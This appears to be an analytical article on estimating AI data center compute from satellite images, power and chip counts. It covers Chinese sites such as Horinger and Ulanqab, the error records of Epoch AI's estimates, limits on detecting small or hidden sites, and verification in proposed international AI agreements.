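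China's largest AI site may instead be the campus that the energy company Envision opened in Ulanqab on 6 August 2026. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) calls it the country's largest AI computing park, with a planned capacity of 2 GW. An official figure for all of Inner Mongolia helps check how much of that was running. The region's computing capacity had reached 363,000 petaflops by August 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026). If officials counted in 16-bit numbers, as the national agencies do, that equals roughly 360,000 H100s.

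The published estimates for Horinger and VNET's campus add up to 204,000 H100e, a little over half of the regional total, so they are consistent with it. At a peak PUE of 1.4 and Horinger's ratio of chips to power, Envision's 2 GW of facility power would support nearly 700,000 H100e, which is almost twice the total the region reports. Most of that 2 GW must therefore have been empty or unbuilt in August.

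## How close the estimates have come to known figures

Nobody outside Huawei knows whether the estimate of 81,000 H100e for Horinger is right, so we have to judge the methods at sites where someone has disclosed or documented all or part of the true figure.

Heim and Pilz doubted in late 2024 that satellite images could reveal much about the number or type of chips at a site or the power they consume. Their doubt is reasonable because identical roofs can cover very different hardware, and cooling equipment reflects the power use its designers planned for, which can differ from what the computers draw.

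The Federation of American Scientists does not recommend using images to measure computing either, so the disagreement is mostly about power, as are most of the published checks.

### Epoch AI's checks on power

Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its model's estimates nearly matched it in both. In other cases it had only a looser reference value, such as an IT power estimate calculated from a known number of chips, and the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. Epoch AI also expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

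The model is probably less accurate on new sites than these figures suggest, because Epoch AI reduced its largest error partly by tuning it on the same reference data, along with theoretical considerations. A model tuned to fit one set of sites usually does worse on others. The standard way to check for this is to set some sites aside, tune the model on the rest, and test it on those set aside. Epoch AI attributes the factor of 1.4 to "additional analysis" but doesn't say whether that analysis included such a test. The factor does leave some room for larger errors on new sites, since the largest error among the reference values was a factor of 1.3 (1 ÷ 0.77).

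The two near-perfect results look too good. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and 80% of them are within a factor of 1.4, only about 15% of estimates should be within 5% of the truth, and two out of two would be that close about 2% of the time. The two cases were probably easier than most. One is presumably Omaha, where the "true" capacity is a nominal figure from a permit, much like the catalog figures behind the model, rather than a measurement of the heat.

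Reference values based on chip quantity are less certain because they depend on assumptions about servers and networking, so some of the spread from 77% to 118% may come from errors in those values rather than in the model.

Under the same bell curve, half of all estimates are within about 20% of the truth and about one in 120 is wrong by more than a factor of two. A fourfold error, like the one Epoch AI made at Fairwater by misidentifying the equipment, would almost never happen. The factor of 1.4 is therefore best read as the error for sites where the analyst identified the cooling correctly.

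Every site that Epoch AI names in describing these checks is in the United States, as one would expect, since a reference value normally comes from a permit or from a company that has disclosed its chips. There is therefore little public evidence that the factor of 1.4 holds in China or the Gulf. If Chinese operators buy different chillers or run them at different temperatures, the error could be larger, and it would probably go in the same direction at every Chinese site.

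The closest thing to a foreign test was in Karlsruhe, where a similar method overestimated by only 7.7%. But the chillers there remove less than a tenth of the heat that the running buildings at Horinger produce.

A Chinese energy review could provide a better test because it gives a site's expected annual electricity use. The analyst would still have to assume what share of its capacity the site uses on average. If that share is between 60% and 80%, the analyst can determine the capacity only to within about 15% either way, which is still narrower than a factor of 1.4.

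### Abilene and Colossus

Epoch AI's six sources for the Stargate campus in Abilene range from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building. The highest figure is 37% above the lowest, even though this is one of the best-documented AI sites in the world.

Epoch AI chose 147 MW, near the bottom of the range, because it considered that figure the most trustworthy and consistent. The midpoint was about 165 MW. If 147 MW is right, an analyst with only one of the six sources could have overestimated the building's capacity by up to 29% or underestimated it by up to 5%. The six sources may not be fully independent, because a press report and a permit can both repeat the developer's planned figure.

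At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, estimates from cooling equipment range from about 200 to 500 MW, which the Federation considers in line with the published capacity of 300 MW. This is a weak test, because the top of the range is 2.5 times the bottom. The site has about 200,000 chips, so the range is 1 to 2.5 kW per chip, and someone who knew the number of chips could have guessed that range without an image.

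The 300 MW figure also leaves out xAI's gas turbines. Epoch AI later estimated 340 MW of IT power, which would mean about 476 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4. The range estimated from the cooling equipment also includes that figure, but barely.

### From megawatts to chips

Estimating the number of chips from power seems to work well when the analyst knows the chip type. According to SpaceX, the first part of Colossus 2 has about 110,000 chips on 210 MW. Using Epoch AI's factor of 1.74 and the 1.2 kW version of the B200, the estimate for 210 MW is about 100,000 chips, or 9% too low. Using the standard B200, which draws 1 kW, the estimate is 121,000, or 10% too high.

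This assumes that the 210 MW is IT power, which is very likely. If it were facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4, there would be only 1.36 kW of IT power per chip, which would leave almost nothing for memory, processors and network equipment.

It is also an easy case, since the factor of 1.74 comes from the same kind of rack. Huawei has not disclosed the figures needed for a similar test at Horinger. Still, the result suggests that Heim and Pilz's objection about the number of chips is mostly about the type of chip.

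Inferences about chip type have no comparable record. Epoch AI publishes error figures for its power model but none for how often it correctly infers a site's chips from the owner's purchases. Its own estimates show how much depends on those inferences:

| Site | Owner's chips | H100e per MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Google Pryor (North) | Google | More than 1,340 |
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia | 1,240 |
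| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Nvidia | 1,210 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia | 1,180 |
| Google Omaha | Google, four models | 840 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium2 | 790 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei | 480 |

The figure for Pryor is a minimum. Its 637,000 H100e put it among Epoch AI's top five sites by computing capacity, but it was not among the top five by power, so it must have had less than 473 MW, the power of the fifth site on that list.

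Google owns both the Pryor and Omaha data centers and uses its own chips, yet Epoch AI estimates that Pryor has at least 60% more computing power per megawatt than Omaha. An analyst therefore needs to know which generation of chips a data center uses as well as who owns it. The opening date is an imperfect guide to the generation because owners can replace chips.

Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to grow from 199,000 H100e on 237 MW to 904,000 H100e on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. If Google kept all the current chips, the additional 158 MW would have to provide about 4,500 H100e per megawatt, nearly four times the figure for Colossus 2. The projected growth therefore probably also involves replacing chips in the existing halls with newer ones. An image of the roof might show little or no change while that happened.

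### Capacity and consumption

Heim and Pilz's objection about power *consumption* has held up best. Every check on power compares an estimate of capacity with another estimate or with a documented capacity. No one seems to have published a comparison with a data center's metered load, for these estimates or for those from thermal images. The Federation's study describes estimates from cooling equipment as approximations of capacity, not measurements of energy use.

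Analysts instead multiply the capacity by an assumed load. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* did this for 403 American sites with an average facility power of 39.9 MW. At full load all year, they would use

403 × 39.9 MW × 8,760 hours ≈ 141 TWh

The study tried four loads between 48% and 70% of capacity, which gave totals between 68 and 99 TWh. Its central assumption, 58%, gave 82 TWh. The highest total is 46% above the lowest, even though the buildings and their capacities are the same in every case.

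Epoch AI's range for average consumption, 60% to 80% of capacity, is higher. Both ranges may be right, because the 403 sites include many ordinary cloud data centers, and AI sites probably run closer to their limits. But an analyst who used both ranges could only say that a site abroad with 100 MW of capacity uses between 48 and 80 MW on average.

### Rival estimates and revisions

A second, independent set of estimates for the same sites would be a useful check, and SemiAnalysis is the obvious source. Around the beginning of 2026, it released a public ranking of the ten largest AI data centers, based on its commercial model of 5,000 facilities. *Data Centers 2026* (2026), an article in the industry newsletter Data Center Richness, compared the ranking with Epoch AI's database, which then covered 17 campuses. Epoch AI expected Amazon's New Carlisle campus to be the first to reach 1 GW of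 IT power, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

Much of that disagreement is about what to count. Epoch AI groups only buildings that are close together, whereas SemiAnalysis also ranks groups of campuses that can train a model together over fast network links. SemiAnalysis's top two groups were Google's clusters around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio. The Omaha cluster includes sites in Council Bluffs, Iowa.

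According to Data Center Richness, SemiAnalysis estimated that the Columbus cluster had more than 1 GW of computing capacity, of which about 500 MW was for AI. Treating the full gigawatt as AI capacity would overstate it by a factor of about two, a larger error than Epoch AI expects in most of its power estimates. The rankings are weak evidence of either company's accuracy without both companies' megawatt figures for the same buildings on the same date.

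New Carlisle did pass 1 GW, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, which puts it at 1,037 MW. This only weakly confirms the forecast because the figure is Epoch AI's own later estimate. The buildings have no external cooling equipment to count. Epoch AI relied on satellite images, regulatory filings, chip efficiency and third-party reports, and an analyst studying a similar building in China would probably not have the filings.

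An estimator's revisions also give a rough idea of the errors it has caught. Its estimate for Horinger fell 31% between September and November, mostly because it decided that one building was not yet running. The estimate for the other three buildings fell only 10%, from about 90,000 to 81,000 H100e, so its figure for the equipment they hold was fairly stable.

Changes in a database can also reflect construction, as the recent increase at Colossus 2 probably did. An estimate that was right when it was made can become badly out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, a five-month-old figure for the record would be too low by a factor of 1.4, which is as large as the expected error of the cooling model.

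Most sites grow more slowly than the record, but images of foreign sites can be old. Epoch AI has seven high-resolution images of Horinger, the latest from 20 August 2026.

### Sites missing from the count

Estimates can be accurate for every known site and still be far off for a whole country if they miss other sites. Heim and Pilz write about the spread of computing power, so their argument depends as much on finding all the sites as on estimating each one accurately.

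Epoch AI estimates its coverage by dividing the computing capacity of the sites in its database by the capacity of all the AI chips that manufacturers have delivered. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes the first estimate, 15% in November 2025. The later ones are much higher:

| Date | Sites in the database | Estimated share of the world's AI computing capacity |
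|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | 15% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| 3 December 2026 | 99 | 46% (90% interval: 30% to 79%) |

The first 13 sites in Epoch AI's data center database made up 15% of the world total, and the last 13 added only two percentage points. New sites tend to be smaller than the ones already in the database, and the world total keeps growing, so Epoch AI has to keep finding sites just to maintain its share. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that all the AI chips in Epoch AI's sales database needed over 10 GW of power. By late 2026, 96 sites in the data center database had a combined 15.1 GW of IT power.

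The interval is wide partly because the total is uncertain. The Decoder notes that the sales figures come from financial reports and analysts' estimates. If Epoch AI's estimates for the sites it tracks were exactly right, an interval of 30% to 79% would put the true world total between 58% and 153% of the central estimate. The sales database came out two months after the 15% figure, so part of the increase since then may come from a change in how the total was estimated.

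Epoch AI's coverage cannot reach 100% under its current rules. It mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, but their chips still count toward the world total. It also prioritizes large sites, and acknowledges that many data centers smaller than 100 MW could together hold significant computing capacity.

Coverage in China is much lower than 46%, although Epoch AI accepts smaller sites outside the United States to balance its database. Its estimates for Horinger, VNET's Ulanqab campus and Alibaba's Zhangbei site add up to about 236,000 H100e, or 13% of the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counted inside China for 2025. Adding Huawei's Wuhu site, assuming it is as large as Horinger, raises the share to 18%. The real share is probably lower, because Chinese companies have installed more chips since ChinaTalk's count.

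Completeness is hard to measure even in the United States. An estimate based on International Energy Agency figures puts the electricity use of all American hyperscale data centers at about 120 TWh. The study of 403 such sites covers between 56% and 82% of that total, and the range comes entirely from the assumed load.

### The largest error for a site abroad

For a known site in China, the chip type is the largest source of error unless there is evidence of who supplied the chips. VNET's campus in Ulanqab is a good example because its tenant is unconfirmed. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time in Epoch AI's estimate of 123,000 H100e, which assumes Huawei 910Cs.

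| What is uncertain | Possible range | Resulting H100e |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | A factor of 1.4 either way | 88,000 to 172,000 |
| Chip type, if the tenant bought legally | Nvidia H20 or Huawei 910C | 42,000 to 123,000 |
| Chip type, including smuggled chips | Nvidia H20 to Nvidia B200 | 42,000 to 318,000 |
| Occupancy rate | Half full to completely full | 62,000 to 123,000 |

The capacity differs by a factor of 2.9 between the two legal types of chip, compared with about 2 between the low and high ends of the power range. The top of the range for smuggled chips is unlikely, because it would take about 127,000 B200s in one place, but a mixture of chips is quite possible.

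The ranking of errors changes if the chips are known, as at Horinger, where cooling capacity and the occupancy rate matter most. If the cooling equipment is not visible, or the analyst has confused dry coils with cooling towers, the power estimate can become the largest source of error.

The table leaves out average use because it does not affect an estimate of how many chips a site holds. It does affect estimates of how much electricity a site consumes or how much computing it does in a year. A range of 48% to 80% of capacity makes those estimates uncertain by a factor of about 1.7, which is still less than the difference between an H20 and a 910C. For a national total, undiscovered sites could matter more than all of these errors, since the Chinese sites with published estimates hold less than a fifth of the country's AI computing capacity.

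## Where the estimates fail

Most published estimates cover large data centers that somebody has already found. The chance of finding the rest depends mostly on their size, because a small enough data center looks like many other buildings.

### Sites too small to recognize

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) tried to determine how small a data center can get before outsiders can no longer find it. Their July analysis from the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, *How to Catch a GPU*, considers this question for international agreements that would limit AI computing.

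In these estimates, 10,000 H100e produce roughly 10 MW of heat. Removing that much heat takes cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. Yet the computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, and few buildings that small have such equipment. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

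A site with 1,000 H100e, or about 1 MW, would more likely have air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital, hotel or office. Only 3% of American commercial buildings have central chillers, but those buildings have 19% of the floor space. A 100 H100e facility fits entirely in a 12-meter container cooled by packaged air conditioners, which 43% of commercial buildings have.

A site without cooling towers can still be a large AI data center, because some have only air-cooled chillers. Counting fans works for those too. At the 53.3 kW per fan that Barth and colleagues found, a 10 MW site needs about 190 fans, or eight of the 24-fan boxes at Abilene. A 1 MW site needs 19 fans, which fit on one box.

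Koopmanschap and Barten may be a little too pessimistic about 1 MW sites. By their own figures, the average American building with a central chiller is about six times as large as the average commercial building, so a big chiller on a tiny building would look odd. But small data centers can also occupy part of an existing office or industrial building, as the Federation of American Scientists notes, and a chiller would look normal there.

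Their ratings for physical detection, assuming that nobody is trying to hide the site, are:

| Method | What it requires | 100,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 1,000 H100e | 100 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Nothing from the other country | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones | Access to its airspace | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
| Electricity records | Help from its utilities | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |

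Electricity records are worse than images for identifying AI data centers of 10,000 H100e because many other customers draw 10 MW around the clock, including smelters, paper mills and large hospitals. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined 10,275 MW, or an average of 75 MW each. A utility would notice a 10 MW load but could not tell from its size that the customer runs AI chips.

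Documents sometimes reveal computing capacity too small to detect in satellite images. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Together, those chips would draw well under 100 kW.

The 10 MW threshold for recognizing data centers in satellite images is based on tests of one program, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025). According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, so the test had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the true limit could be anywhere in that range. Four misses are also weak evidence, because a program that recognized half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap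 and Barten acknowledge that one study cannot establish the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Finding data centers across a whole country is harder than recognizing one in a given image. The United States has almost 6 million commercial buildings, so a program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would raise about 6,000 false alarms. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the whole world had only 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW. Someone would have to check each alarm against other evidence. This is why the Federation can doubt that analysts could find even very large data centers from images alone, while Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW.

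The limit is on power, because cooling equipment depends on the heat the chips produce, not their speed. A 10 MW site could have about 4,800 H100 equivalents with Horinger's chips and about 11,800 with Colossus 2's. As chips become more efficient, a site just below the limit can do more computing.

### Hidden sites and the count of chips

If an operator is trying to hide the site, all three physical methods only partly work at 100,000 H100e and fail at 10,000 and below. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they say that researchers have hardly studied concealment.

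An operator can change a building's appearance more easily than its power needs. The site still needs a supply of electricity, a way to release the heat, and people to build and maintain it. These demands grow with size, which supports the description of data centers as "costly to conceal" in Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes infrared images as particularly promising for this problem, because the heat of so many chips is hard to mask. That seems optimistic for searching. One HotSat-2 image covers 16 square kilometers, so an analyst needs a good idea of where to look, and many factories are warm too. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that outsiders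 are much more likely to notice the construction and maintenance of an underwater data center than its operation.

Counting chips limits how large a hidden cluster could be, whatever the site looks like. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which it traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that further work could trace most of these, leaving roughly a million, which would mean a hidden cluster could not be much larger than that.

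A limit of a million chips is loose because it allows a secret site with more than twice the roughly 440,000 chips that Colossus 2 had in August. Such a site would draw more than a gigawatt, and its power supply and cooling would reveal it long before the chip count did. The limit is more useful for estimating how many mid-sized hidden sites there could be, since a million chips would fill ten sites of 100,000 or a hundred of 10,000.

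The million is also the difference between two large estimates, so a small error in either one can change it a lot. If the total of 20.2 million is 5% too low, the calculation leaves out another million chips. An error of that size is plausible, because Epoch AI's figures for two generations of Nvidia chips differed from Jensen Huang's by 8% and 15%, though in opposite directions.

A chip with a known owner can still be in an unknown place. Epoch AI has traced 78% of chips to their owners, but the sites in its database hold only about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. The two percentages use different units, but together they suggest that around a third of the world's AI computing belongs to known companies at sites outside the database. If one of those companies or its government hid a cluster, the cluster's chips could be among the 15.7 million counted as traced. Diversion is another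 gap. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers alone brought the equivalent of at least 290,000 H100 chips to China through 2025.

For China, the limit is even weaker because Epoch AI's ownership data do not show which companies bought Huawei's chips. An analyst would have to start from the country's entire stock of chips and subtract those at the few sites whose contents are known.

### Missing, old and misplaced images

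Many failures would happen even if a country hid nothing. Clouds are the most common cause, though they delay free images more than they prevent them. If a satellite passes every three days and the sky is clear one time in five, the average wait for a usable picture is about 15 days. That delay hardly matters for finding out when a roof was built, but it does for catching a plume on a cold morning. Inner Mongolia is dry, while the parts of Southeast Asia where Chinese companies rent chips are often cloudy. Radar satellites work through cloud, but the Federation of American Scientists leaves their use for data centers to future research.

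Analysts start with news and documents because satellite images are expensive. At $15 per square kilometer, the bottom of the usual price range, one set of images of Inner Mongolia would cost about $18 million, and one of all China about $144 million. Following known sites is much cheaper, but one $1,000 image a month of each of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database would still cost about $1.2 million a year, which is a lot for a research group.

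Restrictions on commercial imagery have mainly affected the Gulf. The first buildings of the Stargate site near Abu Dhabi may already be running, but the only sharp picture Epoch AI has of them is more than a year old.

Old images are a problem even where nobody restricts them. Memphis's utility marked the Colossus substations on a Google Earth image that was 15 months old. A four-month project like Colossus could start and finish in that time without appearing in the image.

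An analyst who copies a location from a Chinese map to a satellite image without converting the coordinates can end up looking at the wrong building. Chinese rules require public maps to use a coordinate system that shifts locations by roughly 100 to 700 meters, while satellite images normally use the global standard. Near Huawei's Horinger campus, a shift of 700 meters could be enough for an analyst to confuse Huawei's halls with a bank's data center.

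Campuses that mix AI with ordinary computing cause a different error. Epoch AI counts only the capacity of specialized AI chips at a site, so an analyst has to decide how much of the cooling serves them. Suppose AI servers take up a tenth of a building's floor and draw ten times as much power per square meter as the other servers. The AI servers then use more than half of the building's power, but the building needs 1.9 times as much cooling as an ordinary data center of the same size, a difference that is easy to overlook.

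Estimates can also be far off because they omit many sites that nobody has examined. Published site estimates leave out some of the chips that ChinaTalk counted inside China. At Horinger's ratio of chips to power, these chips would need about 3.3 GW. They could fit in about 140 Chinese data centers of average size without anyone hiding them.

### What no outside image shows

Images show neither the chips nor how they are connected. Epoch AI notes that the buildings it counts as one data center "may or may not be networked together". Two sites with 100,000 H100e each can therefore differ in the largest AI model they could train if one is a single cluster and the other is ten separate clusters.

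It is also impossible to see whether the chips are training a model or serving users, because a company can switch the same servers between the two without changing anything on the roof. Even a power meter inside the building might not show which they are doing. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, it is difficult to classify a chip's work from measurements such as power use when a government is trying to mislead the inspectors, though temporary access to the operator's code would make it more feasible.

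A third unknown is how heavily the operator uses the chips. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a reasonably accurate measurement of a site's energy use could be converted into a rough estimate of the computing done there, which would be enough to detect large violations. The conversion still requires knowing which chips the site uses.

Outsiders often cannot tell who uses a site. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI as saying that even a perfect analysis of a data center can leave the group "in the dark about who uses it, and how much they use". AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from large cloud companies, whose buildings serve many customers.

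A data center's user can also be in another country. A perfect satellite survey of China would miss the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, and a survey of Malaysia would count some of that capacity as Malaysian. The company name on a building may not help identify the user either, because corporate ownership can be opaque. C4ADS gives Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, as an example.

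### What proposed AI agreements expect of satellites

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals from 2024 and 2025 for checking whether countries keep an agreement to limit AI. Six include satellite surveillance, seven include on-site inspectors, and five include protection for whistleblowers. They found that the proposals focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones.

Some proposals would require licenses for computers far too small to check with satellite images, though satellites might help enforce their bans on larger ones. Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* (2025) would require a license for computers that perform 10¹⁷ operations per second and prohibit those above 10¹⁹. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) sets both limits ten times higher. If these are 16-bit operations, licensing would start at about 100 H100s under the first proposal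 and 1,000 under the second, and the bans at about 10,000 and 100,000.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would start monitoring at a much lower level of 16 H100s, or two servers. The draft regulates training runs that use more than 10²² operations in total and prohibits those above 10²⁴. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would reach the lower threshold in about 18 days, and 1,000 H100s would reach the higher one in about a month. A site with 1,000 H100s is too small for satellites to pick out, so finding one would require other evidence. An appendix describes ways to locate existing chips and bring them under monitoring.

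Governments negotiating over nuclear tests faced a similar choice. According to War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security, they disagreed over how much uncertainty to accept, and the treaty they signed in 1963 left out underground tests, which needed intrusive checks. Data centers and their power sources are moderately easy to monitor, according to the magazine, because an agreement could require the operators of known sites to produce logs of what their computers have done.

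Wasil and colleagues expect more from satellites than the other proposals do. They say that images with a resolution finer than one meter could identify specialized cooling units and the movement of computing equipment. This is true of cooling units at large sites, but identifying equipment movements is doubtful because a truck carrying servers looks like any other truck. They also say that each method has gaps, and that combining satellites with others, such as inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers, would cover them. They compare this use of satellites to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks governments' declarations against images and uses the images to plan inspections.

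Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect much less. They propose six main ways to check compliance:

- security features built into the chips;
- devices that record the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things like power use;
- whistleblower programs;
- interviews with staff;
- work by national intelligence agencies.

The paper lists satellite images only among its "less robust" supplements. Lennart Heim, a coauthor, had already argued in 2024 that such images reveal little about computing power.

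*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. These visits would also show the type of chip, which outsiders can only infer. According to the report, inspectors might have to visit fairly small sites, because several data centers with around 5,000 chips each could train a large model together. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement started.

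Inspectors cannot visit a site they do not know about, so the proposals also rely on informants. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers a secret network of many small sites. Such a network would need tens of thousands of locations, with technicians visiting each one, and the institute argues that nobody could guarantee that every technician would keep quiet. If 1,000 people know about a project and each independently has a 0.1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63%.

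That assumption is generous, because a government can screen and intimidate its staff. Baker and colleagues say that it is unclear how well whistleblower programs work, and that this depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. With the same 0.1% chance per person, a single site with 20 staff would have only a 2% chance of exposure.
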